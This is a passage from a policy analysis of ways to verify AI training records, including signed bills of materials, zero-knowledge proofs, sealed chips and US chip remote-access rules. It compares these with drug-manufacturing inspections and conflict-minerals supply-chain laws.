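A developer could instead train its model on someone else's platform, which would record what happened. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built a small platform that does this. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and its settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, calculates codes for the input and output files, and signs a list of them, called a "bill of materials", with a secret key. Anyone with the platform's public key can check that the list is genuine and that a given model is the one listed.

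Making the list took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. These were small training runs on a single consumer graphics card, and the platform handles only simple tasks such as classifying images. It also bans custom training code, because a developer might use it to falsify the record. Developers of advanced models write their own training code and would probably reject this ban.

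A signed list is stronger evidence than a developer's own description of its model, but it only identifies files. The platform would sign for a folder of pirated books just as it would for a folder of licensed ones. Vandendriessche and colleagues also note that it wouldn't detect biased data or data planted to corrupt the model. An official with the list would still need to see the files and find out how the developer got them.

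Buyers must also trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a country's consumer protection agency could back the platform, which might reassure buyers in that country but not necessarily in others.

### Proving the calculation without revealing the data

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to show that it followed a declared training method on data it had committed to, without revealing the data. The verifier would not need a trusted platform or the computing power to repeat a segment of the training.

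*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for proving how a model was fine-tuned with LoRA. The developer commits to a list of data sources and their licences, then produces a proof for each training step and combines these into one. The final proof is about 4 to 6 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in less than a fifth of a second. The system's simplified arithmetic raised the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2–3%.

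Making the proof is the slow part. Proving each training step on 2,048 tokens took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds. At that rate, a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps would take about 5 to 9 hours to prove. A 15-trillion-token pretraining run would take one machine about 3,900 years, assuming 2,048 tokens and 16.8 seconds per step. Many machines could share the work, but training all of a large model's weights would also make each step take much more computation to prove.

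These proofs start from a public base model and do not cover how that model was made, so for now they are more relevant to a domestic company that fine-tunes a foreign model than to the model's original developer. They can show that a company used only data from its committed list, but not that the licences on the list are genuine.

### Sealed chips

The most ambitious proposal, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), is to put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. These second processors could combine their measurements across a data centre and sign a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train", without revealing the exact number. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the secret key used to sign the statements, and could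 also destroy the chip.

Such chips could also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run above a certain size if it has no licence. They might stop working unless updated every few months, so that governments could change the rules. Petrie and colleagues argue that the design would have to be fully open for inspection and able to resist attacks by governments, because rival countries would not trust it otherwise.

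A set of sealed chips could show that nobody had ever used them to train a model above a given size, which would cover the undeclared runs that other methods miss. So far, this is only a design. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect that early ones may have to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. The system would not cover existing chips that lack the enclosure.

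| Method | What it could establish | Largest demonstration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating segments (Choi and colleagues) | The declared data and training produced most of this model | Models with up to 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training compute, plus the repeats |
| Copies saved by chips (Shavit) | Known chips did no large undeclared run | None | Tracking chips and inspecting a sample |
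| Signed bill of materials (Vandendriessche and colleagues) | Which files went into a run on the platform | Small models on one graphics card | 0.4 seconds per job |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Akgül and colleagues) | The declared fine-tuning produced this model | LoRA fine-tuning | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Sealed chips (Petrie and colleagues) | Training stayed within a limit, on these chips | None | Unknown |

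### The US rule on remote access to chips

Governments can already control who gets large numbers of advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales to China since 2022, but until recently a Chinese company could rent the same chips in another country and use them over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, concluded in 2009 that selling computing power through the cloud was not an export and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

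A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes this route. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

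Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores roughly 1,000 × 16, or 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 40% of top speed, these would need about 13 months to do 10^25 operations. A company just below the US threshold could therefore still train a model above the EU threshold, but slowly. It could not avoid the US threshold by dividing the work among data centres that share resources, because the rule counts them together.

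*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a rule requiring data centres and chip exporters to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including their direct and indirect owners. The licence requirement depends on what the seller knows, so without this duty a seller could avoid knowing by not asking. The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for another purpose and later used for a restricted customer. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. A January rule (Federal Register, 2026) had already made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition for some exports to China itself.

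The rule controls who can train large models, not how they train them. A data centre can comply without learning anything about a customer's training data. But the developer does not control the data centre's contracts and bills, so these records could help to test a claim about training compute. For example, a developer might report 9 × 10^24 operations when its bills show that it rented 2,000 H100s for 200 days. At 40% of top speed, those chips could have done about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. The developer might have used some of that time for failed experiments or to serve customers, but it would have to explain the difference.

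Those records are more useful to the US government than to other importing countries, because the rule gives those countries no right to see them. The rule also cannot cover Chinese-made chips, and a determined customer may conceal its identity by using a company whose true owner is hard to trace.

### Why the records cannot come later

If a developer finished a model last year, calculating codes for its data files today would prove only that the files exist today. The developer could have removed any pirated books first. Chips cannot produce copies of weights that they never saved, and a neutral platform has no basis for signing a record of a training run that took place somewhere else.

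The developer could train the model again under supervision, but this would cost about as much as the first time. It would also produce a slightly different model, even with the same data and code, so the new record would not describe how the old weights were made. Kuditipudi and colleagues' test can't make up for missing records either, because it needs a record of the data's order made during the original training.

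Some older evidence may survive, such as a backup that an outside company stored and dated during training. Otherwise, a regulator has to rely on the developer's files and staff. A law that requires commitments can therefore work fully only for training that starts after it takes effect. Even many new models would have incomplete records, because a developer can perfectly document how it fine-tuned an old open-weight model while the history of the original weights remains unknown.

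## Inspecting the factory: the precedent of drug manufacturing

For decades drug makers have had to keep records as they work, and governments send inspectors to factories at home and abroad. The standards for production, records and checks are called good manufacturing practice, or GMP. In the United States, a company that violates these standards may not lawfully sell the drug, even if every tablet matches its label.

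### Why a drug that passes every test can be illegal

The rule comes from the legal definition of an adulterated drug. The statute (on GovInfo) covers drugs that contain filth and also any drug whose production methods, facilities or controls do not conform to current good manufacturing practice (GMP). Under the federal regulations (in the eCFR), breaking any one GMP requirement makes a drug adulterated.

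According to FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, a drug that is adulterated in this sense may have nothing wrong with it. The agency usually advises patients to keep taking such a drug, because stopping could be more dangerous. It can still ask a court for permission to seize the drug without direct evidence of a defect. The agency reasons that a factory might test only 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, too few to reveal a rare fault.

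This is an unusually strict process rule. An AI equivalent would bar a model from the market if its developer had not kept the required training records, regardless of the model's test results. Under such a rule, the government does not have to prove harm, but it will sometimes block a good product.

### What GMP requires and what an inspector does

Under GMP, each company designs its own controls but must be able to show that they work. Before selling a drug, the company validates its process, usually by making several full-size batches and testing them more heavily than normal to confirm that the results are consistent. It then keeps a record of every batch, including the source of each ingredient, the weights, times and temperatures, and the names of the people who did and checked each step.

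When something departs from the plan, staff must write a deviation report, find the cause and work out whether other batches have the same problem. The FDA lists these failure investigations among the records that inspectors may see. Before changing its process, a company must assess what the change could do to the drug.

None of this helps if the records are false, so GMP also requires data integrity, meaning that records must be complete, made at the time and traceable to a person. Suppose a substandard batch has a 20% chance of passing a laboratory test. If the laboratory runs the test five times and keeps only a passing result, the batch's chance of reaching patients rises to 67% (1 − 0.8^5). The certificate would look normal, but an inspector could find the deleted failures in the instrument's log, which records who ran each test and when.

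GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) describes three kinds of inspection. The FDA may visit before it approves a drug, to check that the company's application is truthful and that the factory can make the product. It also makes routine surveillance visits to factories whose drugs are already on sale, and for-cause visits after complaints or other signs of trouble. On a surveillance visit, inspectors examine the factory's systems for materials, production, equipment, packaging, laboratory work and quality control. They watch people work, follow selected batches through the records, and ask why any results are missing. The FDA then classifies the inspection as requiring no action, voluntary action by the company, or official action if the problems are serious enough for regulators to intervene.

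### Heparin: an adulterant that resembled the drug

Heparin prevents blood clots, and manufacturers extract it from pig intestines. In late 2007 and early 2008, some American patients who received it had severe allergic reactions and sudden falls in blood pressure. The FDA counted 81 reported deaths with such symptoms from January 2007 onwards but could not establish how many heparin had caused.

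The standard test for heparin measured how strongly a sample slowed the clotting of blood plasma. Someone in the Chinese supply chain had mixed in oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheap substance made by chemically altering a material from animal cartilage. Like heparin, it is a long chain of sugars with many sulfate groups, and it also slows clotting. The heparin therefore passed, even though the adulterant made up 5% to 20% of the first contaminated samples the FDA analysed. Testing more vials the same way would not have helped, because the test could not distinguish the two substances. Chemists found the adulterant with nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals how a molecule's atoms are arranged, and such tests then became standard for heparin.

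The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that made the active ingredient for Baxter, the main American supplier involved, because it had confused the plant with another of a similar name. An earlier inspection might not have prevented the deaths, because the adulterant had probably entered the raw heparin before it reached the plant. But it could at least have exposed the plant's poor systems for checking its suppliers, which inspectors found in February 2008.

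### Valsartan: an impurity nobody was looking for

The contamination of valsartan, a common drug for high blood pressure, seems to have been accidental. In 2011 the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai approved a process change that it hoped would produce more of the drug at a lower cost. The new process used the solvent dimethylformamide, a little of which broke down into dimethylamine. At a later step, workers added nitrite to destroy a dangerous leftover chemical, and the nitrite reacted with the dimethylamine to form NDMA, which probably causes cancer in humans.

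The tablets contained the right amount of valsartan and lowered blood pressure as they should. Nobody identified the NDMA until June 2018, after a customer complained about an unexplained signal in a solvent test. Recalls began the next month.

Some 320-milligram tablets contained about 16 micrograms of NDMA, roughly 170 times the 0.096 micrograms the FDA considered acceptable per day. But that is only 0.005% of 320 milligrams. Under the usual guideline, manufacturers did not have to report impurities unless they exceeded 0.05%, ten times that level, or there was reason to suspect something unusually toxic. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose from the recalled batches every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer among them, an effect too small for any doctor to have noticed by watching patients.

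GMP required the company to assess its new process before using it, and the FDA later cited the company for failing to consider what the solvent could turn into. But the FDA had inspected the plant in 2017 without discovering the NDMA. It said afterwards that inspectors could not have been expected to find it, because nobody had anticipated the reaction, so nobody had tested for NDMA or kept records that would have shown it. Inspection works best when somebody already understands what can go wrong. Once chemists understood the reaction, laboratories could test every batch for NDMA, which made product testing much more useful.

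### Inspecting factories in other countries

Drugs made abroad for American patients must meet the same GMP requirements as those made at home. The FDA cannot force a factory in India or China to admit its inspectors, but if a factory delays or refuses an inspection, US law treats its drugs as adulterated. The agency can also put a factory on an import alert, which lets border officials detain its products without testing them. It made 75 additions to import alerts in the 2024 fiscal year, 39% of them for sites in China, according to GMP Publishing. For the active ingredients of GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, the FDA instead keeps a "green list" of foreign sources it has verified, and border officials can stop ingredients from any other foreign source.

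FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* counts 546 foreign surveillance and for-cause inspections in the 2025 fiscal year, six more than the year before. Domestic inspections rose from 432 to 702. The agency's catalogue listed about 2,580 foreign manufacturing sites, so at this rate it would average one visit per site about every five years. That is far more frequent than the roughly once in 110 years for foreign food facilities, but a factory can change its process many times in five years.

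Over a longer period, however, foreign inspections fell. Including inspections before approval, GAO counted 621 in the 2023 fiscal year, compared with 977 in 2019. Inspections in China fell from 167 to 90. The FDA postponed many surveillance inspections during the pandemic, and the number of factories that it had never inspected, or had not inspected for five years, increased. Between October 2021 and June 2024 the agency hired 105 inspectors into its general pool of about 230 posts and lost the same number. Seven of the nine posts in its China office were vacant. GAO's *FDA* (2026) reports that trouble recruiting, training and keeping staff had led to deficiencies in the agency's oversight, and FDA (2026) acknowledged in August that travel limits how many inspections it can do.

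The FDA has also usually told foreign factories about inspections weeks or months ahead, partly because of visas, while giving American plants little or no notice. Its inspectors generally relied on the foreign factory to provide an interpreter. In 2022 the agency began a trial of unannounced visits in India and China, and by May 2024 it had made 94 in India and 16 in China. Travel restrictions, visa rules and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security slowed the work in China. Pharma Manufacturing (2025) reported that the FDA expanded unannounced foreign inspections in 2025 despite cuts to its budget and staff. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* describes a further rise but gives no totals.

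Advance notice seems to affect inspection results a great deal. *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (George Ball, 2025) describes a working paper that compared announced and unannounced FDA inspections of the same Indian plants. The odds of the worst outcome, official action, were nearly 250% higher when the inspection was unannounced. If a plant had a 10% chance of that outcome with notice, it would have about a 28% chance without notice.

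The comparison is imperfect because the announced visits came before the trial, and the plants may have changed since. For safety reasons, the FDA also sent two inspectors on unannounced visits, whereas most earlier inspectors had gone alone, and two inspectors may find more problems than one. Even so, the difference is large enough to make results from announced visits hard to trust.

Governments can make fewer inspection visits by relying on one another's inspections. Under a mutual recognition agreement, the FDA can use a foreign regulator's reports in place of its own visits once it has assessed that the regulator's inspections meet American requirements. The FDA has had such agreements with the EU since 2017, the United Kingdom since 2021 and Switzerland since 2023. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* lists 393 inspections that the agency recognised in the 2025 fiscal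 year, none of them in China or India. The agreements help in those two countries mainly by freeing American inspectors to go there, although the FDA can now also use its partners' reports on inspections outside their own borders.

Closer cooperation is harder. According to RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*, a European Medicines Agency report on makers of active ingredients found that regulators readily shared inspection plans but made only moderate progress on sharing reports, and that joint inspections had halved.

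The FDA can also ask for records without visiting. In the 2025 fiscal year it reviewed 141 sets of records for drug applications, and 74% of the requests went abroad. Requesting records is cheap, but the company chooses what to send and nobody sees the factory. Some companies send nothing, and RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* reports that the FDA warned two Chinese ingredient makers for refusing. The agency may not know about other companies. Hagstrom and Mizell's *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the FDA proposed to close a loophole that allowed foreign factories to keep raw drug materials out of its sight.

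### Whether better process control means better drugs

Tests of drugs on sale have mostly not shown that factories with weak oversight make worse drugs. FDA laboratories tested 323 products from around the world, including more than 100 from India, and all of them met US standards, according to a statement quoted by the FDA Law Blog. Even with no failures among the Indian products tested, the failure rate for Indian drugs overall could still be 2% or 3%.

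Another FDA study, *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US*, also measured consistency, using a measure called Ppk. This is the distance from the average result to the nearest permitted limit, divided by three standard deviations. Suppose tablets must contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled dose. A factory whose tablets average 100%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, has a Ppk of 10 ÷ 6, or 1.67. If the average slips to 96%, the Ppk falls to 1. Samples would normally still pass, but tablets would be much more likely to fall outside the limits. For some generic drugs, American manufacturers were no more consistent than Indian and other Asian ones, and perhaps slightly less so. The researchers concluded that region alone was not a reliable guide to quality, though their sample could not represent the whole market.

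*Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025) counted harm to patients and reached a different result. American companies and regulators keep the location of a drug's factory confidential, so the researchers identified it from a database of drug labels. They compared generics with the same active ingredient, form and route into the body. The sample had 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93% of them from India, and 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies, according to *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. After an adjustment for the volume sold, drugs made in India had 54% more reports of serious adverse events, such as hospitalisation, disability or death, than American equivalents (Becker's Hospital Review's *Generic drugs from India linked to more severe adverse events*). Indiana University adds that older generics accounted for the finding. These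 have the thinnest profits, so their makers have the most reason to cut costs.

The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance objected that adverse event reports show a link between a drug and an event but don't prove that the drug caused it (ThePrint's *Top pharma alliance refutes ‘ill-researched’ US study linking Indian generics*). People can also name the wrong manufacturer in a report. Ball, who co-wrote the study, replies that such random errors would tend to hide a difference, not create one. That is right, but systematic errors could create one. If companies with Indian factories passed on complaints more diligently, or supplied sicker patients, their drugs would have more reports without being any worse.

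Both sets of findings could be correct. Laboratories check drugs against known standards, which contaminated heparin and valsartan would have met at the time. Adverse event reports can reveal faults that nobody has thought to test for, but they are very noisy.

Both kinds of study use country as a rough stand-in for how well factories work, so neither measures process control directly. Inspection results even point the other way. In the 2025 fiscal year, 21.6% of inspections in the United States led to the worst classification, compared with 17.9% in India and 8.0% in China. The differences may reflect which factories had advance warning more than which were better. The case for GMP therefore depends more on known failures and the reasoning behind GMP than on proof that factories with good inspection results make safer drugs.

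Some critics now want more product testing as well. MedShadow reports that two doctors, Kevin Schulman and Arthur Kellermann, want independent laboratories to routinely test drugs on the market, because the FDA cannot otherwise verify its claim that all generics are equally safe and effective. The FDA's *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026) argues that safety depends on inspections and post-sale monitoring as well as manufacturers' own tests. Neither position treats one kind of evidence as sufficient.

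### What would carry over to AI

A training log resembles a batch record. It can show which data the model saw at each step, which settings the developer used, and when the run failed and restarted. A drug maker would call Google's accidental penalty on a Gemini model's written reasoning a deviation, and a GMP-style rule would have required Google to record it, find the cause and check whether other runs had the same fault. The valsartan case is an even closer parallel, because a developer that changes a grader to improve a model's coding may, like Huahai, cause an unintended effect that its usual tests do not measure.

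Validation is much harder to transfer to AI. A drug maker can repeat its process before selling anything, because it expects to make the same drug thousands of times. A full training run for a frontier model costs so much that a developer usually does it only once. The developer can try its methods on smaller models, but this doesn't show that the large run will go the same way. Fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat, so a regulator could more reasonably ask a developer to show that its safety training gives similar results several times in a row.

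Much of GMP exists to keep each new batch of tablets the same as those used in the original trials. AI mostly lacks this problem because copies of a model's weights don't vary. It arises only with a foreign API, where the developer can change the model. A duty to assess and report changes would be at least as useful there as it is in a drug factory.

The larger obstacle is that there is no agreed good practice for training. A drug inspector knows why a skipped sterilisation step matters, but an AI inspector would not know whether filtering data once instead of twice makes a model less safe. The AI inspector could check compliance with exact rules, such as China's 5% limit on unacceptable content in a data source, or with the developer's own written plan. But a full adulteration rule would be premature, because it would ban models for departing from practices that nobody has shown to make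 models safer. A narrower rule that denied market access to developers that falsify their records or refuse an inspection would not depend on knowing which practices make models safer.

A foreign inspector who visited a developer could settle some questions much better than others:

| Question | What the inspector could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use a known collection of pirated books? | Stored data, download logs, staff messages and interviews | Whether it had deleted files or kept them elsewhere |
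| Could a grader see the model's reasoning? | The code and settings for each stage of training | Whether the logs omit any runs |
| Did staff follow the company's safety procedures? | Logs, incident records and separate interviews | Whether the procedures make the model safer |
| Is this the model the country imports? | Whether the developer's weights match the imported file | For an API, which model the servers will run next month |
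| Does the model have hidden faults? | Earlier versions and failed tests, which suggest where to look | Faults that nobody has thought of, as with NDMA |

Surprise inspections would matter even more at an AI company than at a drug factory, because deleting a folder takes seconds while cleaning a dirty production line takes days. Eight weeks' notice would give a company plenty of time to prepare a consistent false history of how a model was trained. Cryptographic commitments made during training would limit this kind of falsification. By visiting, inspectors could also get information that the commitments can't provide, such as an engineer's explanation of why a dataset has no purchase record.

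The number of inspections would be manageable. The FDA has thousands of factories to cover, while only a handful of American companies can build the most advanced AI systems. Even with a similar number abroad, a regulator could visit each one several times a year. Getting access abroad would be the hard part. If espionage laws slow inspections of factories that make blood-pressure tablets, a government is unlikely to let foreign officials read the training code of its leading AI company. Mutual recognition would help least with the countries that refuse access, because it requires confidence in their regulators.

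An inspector who did get in would still see only what happened on the developer's premises. Developers buy datasets, hire contractors to write examples and download collections that strangers assembled. As with the raw heparin, the problem may have entered before the material reached the developer. The developer's files might contain an invoice for the data but no evidence of how the seller obtained it.

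## Tracing raw materials: the precedent of conflict minerals

Phone makers have a similar problem with metals. Tantalum goes into the small capacitors that most electronics need. The eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) is one of the world's main sources of tantalum, and armed groups there have occupied or taxed mines for decades. Because tantalum is an element, refined metal from a militia's mine is physically the same as any other tantalum and works just as well in a phone.

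Laws on conflict minerals are therefore the purest kind of process rule. Food and drug rules control production mainly to protect consumers, and a better product test can provide some of that protection, as it did once chemists knew to look for NDMA. A phone containing conflict minerals is no danger to its owner. The laws are meant to protect people who live near the mine, and no test of the phone could do that. Authors' complaints about unpaid copying for AI training likewise concern harm done in making the product.

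### What the laws require

Congress passed section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 to reduce armed groups' income from tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, then wrote the detailed rule. According to SEC's *Conflict Minerals* (2012), it applies to companies whose products need one of these minerals, either to work or to be made. GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024) describes the steps that follow:

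1. The company makes a "reasonable country-of-origin inquiry", usually by surveying its suppliers.
2. If it has reason to believe that the minerals may come from the DRC or a neighbouring country, and may not be recycled, it carries out due diligence. This means trying to establish the minerals' source and chain of custody, the documented record of everyone who held them, and whether armed groups benefited.
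3. It publishes a report on what it did and found.

If a company discovers that its purchases supported armed groups, the law only requires it to report this, as *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* points out. The law doesn't penalise the company for the discovery.

Even the duty to report is weaker than Congress intended. The original rule made companies identify products they had not found to be "DRC conflict free". In 2014 a federal appeals court held that this requirement violated the First Amendment. xAI later invoked the same amendment against California's training data law. After the ruling, SEC staff advised that a company needed an independent audit only if it chose to call its products conflict free. Of the 1,017 companies that reported in 2023, seven submitted an audit. In 2017 the staff said they would not recommend enforcement action against companies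 that left out the due diligence step. This advice does not bind the SEC, but some companies have taken it to mean that nobody will enforce the rule.

The EU's Regulation 2017/821 has applied since January 2021. It covers companies that import the ores and metals themselves, above certain yearly amounts, but not companies that import finished phones. Unlike the American rule, it applies to conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere in the world. Importers must meet standards from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These include looking for risks in the supply chain, acting on them, and checking smelters through independent audits.

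The two laws have recently moved in opposite directions. In October 2025 the European Commission recognised an industry audit scheme for smelters, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process. It was the first scheme to gain this status, according to Linklaters' *EU formally recognises first supply chain due diligence scheme*, and the Commission expects it to reduce importers' paperwork. In the United States, a House committee approved a bill to repeal the disclosure requirement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *HR 7085* (2026), in January. The vote was 30 to 24, according to FastDemocracy's *HR 7085* (2026), and the bill went to the full House in March.

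In June 2026 the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) asked President Trump to end, revise or waive the requirement. The president can waive it on national security grounds, or end it once armed groups no longer benefit from the minerals, though that would be hard to show. The requirement was still in force on 1 June, when companies' latest reports were due, and Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* finds no notable change in the regulations since the 2017 advice.

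### Why auditors go to the smelter

A manufacturer may deal with about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers, and a component can go back and forth between factories several times before it reaches the next tier. The other end of the chain has many small mines, often in remote and dangerous places. In between, nearly all the newly mined metal passes through a limited number of smelters and refiners, which GAO calls a "choke point".

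The smelter is also the last place where anyone can learn much about a metal's origin. Ore arrives in separate loads, with papers, from sellers the smelter has to pay. If a smelter melts nine loads of tin ore from lawful mines with one load of the same size from a militia's mine, every ingot is about one tenth militia tin, and nobody can separate that tin from the rest. An auditor therefore has to check what the smelter buys.

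The EU-recognised audit scheme publishes a list of smelters that meet its standards. Manufacturers send their suppliers a standard questionnaire about which smelters they use and check the answers against the list. In 2023 about 79% of reporting companies used data from an audit programme of this kind. Relying on shared audits is far cheaper than each company sending its own inspectors to Congo.

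Suppliers' answers are often poor, and about 43% of companies mentioned incomplete or inaccurate replies. Some suppliers name every smelter they use for any customer, so a manufacturer may receive the names of smelters that played no part in its products. Smelters also regard the countries they buy from as a commercial secret, and some audit programmes publish only a combined list of countries for all their smelters. A manufacturer can then know that an auditor approved its smelter without knowing which country its tin came from. Some smelters have left the programmes, arguing that the American rule doesn't apply to many of their direct customers.

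### Tags and fingerprints

A smelter's auditor depends on evidence from the mine. In Congo and some neighbouring countries, ore from an approved mine goes into a bag with a tag that documents the ore's journey to the point of export. But the tag identifies only the bag, so someone with spare tags can fill tagged bags with ore from anywhere. Inspections are also too rare to show what is happening at each mine. An approved mine normally needs recertification every year, yet inspectors visited only about two thirds of Congo's small mines between 2017 and 2021.

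In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tagging scheme had let in ore from unapproved mines, some of which armed groups occupied. The ore carried tags from approved mines in North and South Kivu. In December 2023 a group of UN experts found that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu. Six months later they reported that armed groups, including the Rwandan-backed M23, still controlled the trade there, and that some of the minerals went to Rwanda. Rwanda's recorded exports of tantalum, a metal found in coltan ore, rose by 50% in 2023. Global Witness's *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan* (2026) examines the failure of traceability in Rwanda and the companies that export its coltan.

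Germany's geological survey, BGR, has developed a chemical test to check the paperwork. *Tracking conflict minerals in Congo* (Gorski, 2010) describes a version in which an electron microscope first identifies 10,000 to 20,000 mineral grains in an ore sample. A laser then analyses about 50 of them for their elements and isotopes, which also give clues to the ore's age. Deposits differ in these properties, so the scientists compare the results with reference samples from known mines. According to BGR, accredited samplers collect these reference samples and record their locations by GPS.

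The method can distinguish coltan digs that are only a few hundred metres apart. At first BGR made strong claims for it, and its *Coltan fingerprint* describes a test that could "unequivocally localise" a deposit. Its *Introduction to the Analytical Fingerprint* more cautiously presents the test as an optional way to judge whether a shipment's documented origin is plausible, and advises against basing a buying decision on it alone. Checking a documented origin is easier than finding the source of an unknown sample, because the analyst has to compare the ore with only one mine.

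The test must be done before an exporter mixes ore from several mines to fill a container. If 2% of the grains in a mixed load came from a militia's mine, a random sample of 50 grains would include none of them about 36% of the time (0.98^50), and one unusual grain could easily be natural variation. Smelting leaves no grains to examine. Gold is even harder to trace, because miners often process it chemically at the mine. *Distinguishing Between Legally and Illegally Produced Gold in South Africa* (Roberts, Dixon and Merkle) reports that the gold South African police seize is generally a mixture from several mines that nobody can trace to one place.

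Even a perfect match shows only where the ore was mined, not who controlled the mine at the time or whether a militia taxed the lorry on its way to the border. Similarly, a passage recovered from a model's weights doesn't show whether the developer bought the book it came from.

### What companies found out

GAO estimates that 94% of the companies that reported in 2023 carried out due diligence, and that 62% of those could not determine whether their minerals came from the DRC or its neighbours. That share was 53% in 2022 and, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2021), 44% in 2020. Each figure has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points, but the rise since 2020 is probably too large to be due to chance.

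Only 15% of the companies that carried out due diligence in 2023 could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of them said the minerals had not. This is hard to reconcile with conditions at the mines. The International Peace Information Service, a research group, visited 829 mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023 and found that armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 35% of the small tantalum, tin and tungsten mines and 55% of the small gold mines. Some companies may have dropped a suspicious supplier before they reported, and much Congolese gold goes to jewellers in Asia and the Middle East. But a company that could prove its minerals had not benefited armed groups had good reason to say so, while one with doubts could report that it had been unable to find out.

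### Violence and lost income

GAO also tested whether the rule had reduced violence, using data from 2004 to 2022. It compared changes in violence in the parts of eastern Congo that the rule was likely to affect most with changes elsewhere in the region. For example, if the chance of a violent event in a given month rose from 10% to 12% in the less affected territories and from 10% to 17% in the more affected ones, this method would attribute the extra five points to the rule.

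Violence showed no sign of falling overall, and it spread around small gold mines. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of a violent event in any month was 43% to 95% higher than before. According to GAO, gold is easier to carry and harder to trace than the other three minerals, so armed groups moved to where the rule had least effect.

Miners seem to have suffered too. In a 2023 study that GAO cites, Jeffrey Bloem found that the number of workers at the tantalum, tin and tungsten mines in his data fell by 42% to 51%. Bloem suggests that losing their income gave some of them more reason to join an armed group. The House Financial Services Committee letter quotes a Rwandan official complaining that the market had become "Africa-free" instead of conflict-free. A company that cannot tell which Congolese mines militias control can comply most cheaply by buying its tantalum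 elsewhere.

These studies cannot fully separate the effects of the American law from those of other events. Two months after Congress passed the law, Congo's president banned mining in three eastern provinces for about half a year, which must have put miners out of work by itself. GAO used the area of the ban to decide which territories the rule had affected most. The SEC also disputed some of GAO's methods, though GAO made adjustments and found that its conclusions held.

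Defenders reply that nobody should have expected a disclosure rule to end a war rooted in land disputes, ethnic tension and interference by neighbouring governments. They credit the rule with making companies learn about their supply chains. Some evidence from the mines supports them. A 2017 State Department cable reported fewer armed groups around tantalum, tin and tungsten mines, and a 2020 study found that households near mines with tracing schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers, although they did not feel safer. Tracing therefore probably reduced militias' income from traceable minerals. This is a real success for a process rule, but it did little for the region while militias could still make money from gold.

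Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End* quotes a speech in which SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda said that financial disclosure rules do not usually bring about social change. The conflict minerals rule is an unfair test of that view, because regulators stopped pressing companies to comply with its main step three years after the first reports.

### Reversing the burden of proof

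The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, another American law, is much tougher. Since June 2022, customs officials have had to presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, or by a company on a government list. The goods may not enter the United States unless the importer shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that no forced labour was involved. The importer can instead try to show that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company.

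The difference matters most when evidence is scarce. Suppose importers bring in 1,000 shipments, of which 100 involve forced labour, and that reliable evidence exists for only 38% of each kind, the share of companies in GAO's figures that did not report being unable to determine their minerals' origin. Three kinds of law would then have these results:

| Rule | Tainted shipments admitted | Clean shipments refused |
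|---|---|---|
| Importers must disclose what they know | 100 | 0 |
| Government may refuse a shipment if it proves forced labour | 62 | 0 |
| Government presumes forced labour unless the importer disproves it | 0 | 558 |

The presumption blocks 62 more tainted shipments than the second rule, but for each of those it also blocks nine more clean ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harm is and how easily buyers can find another source.

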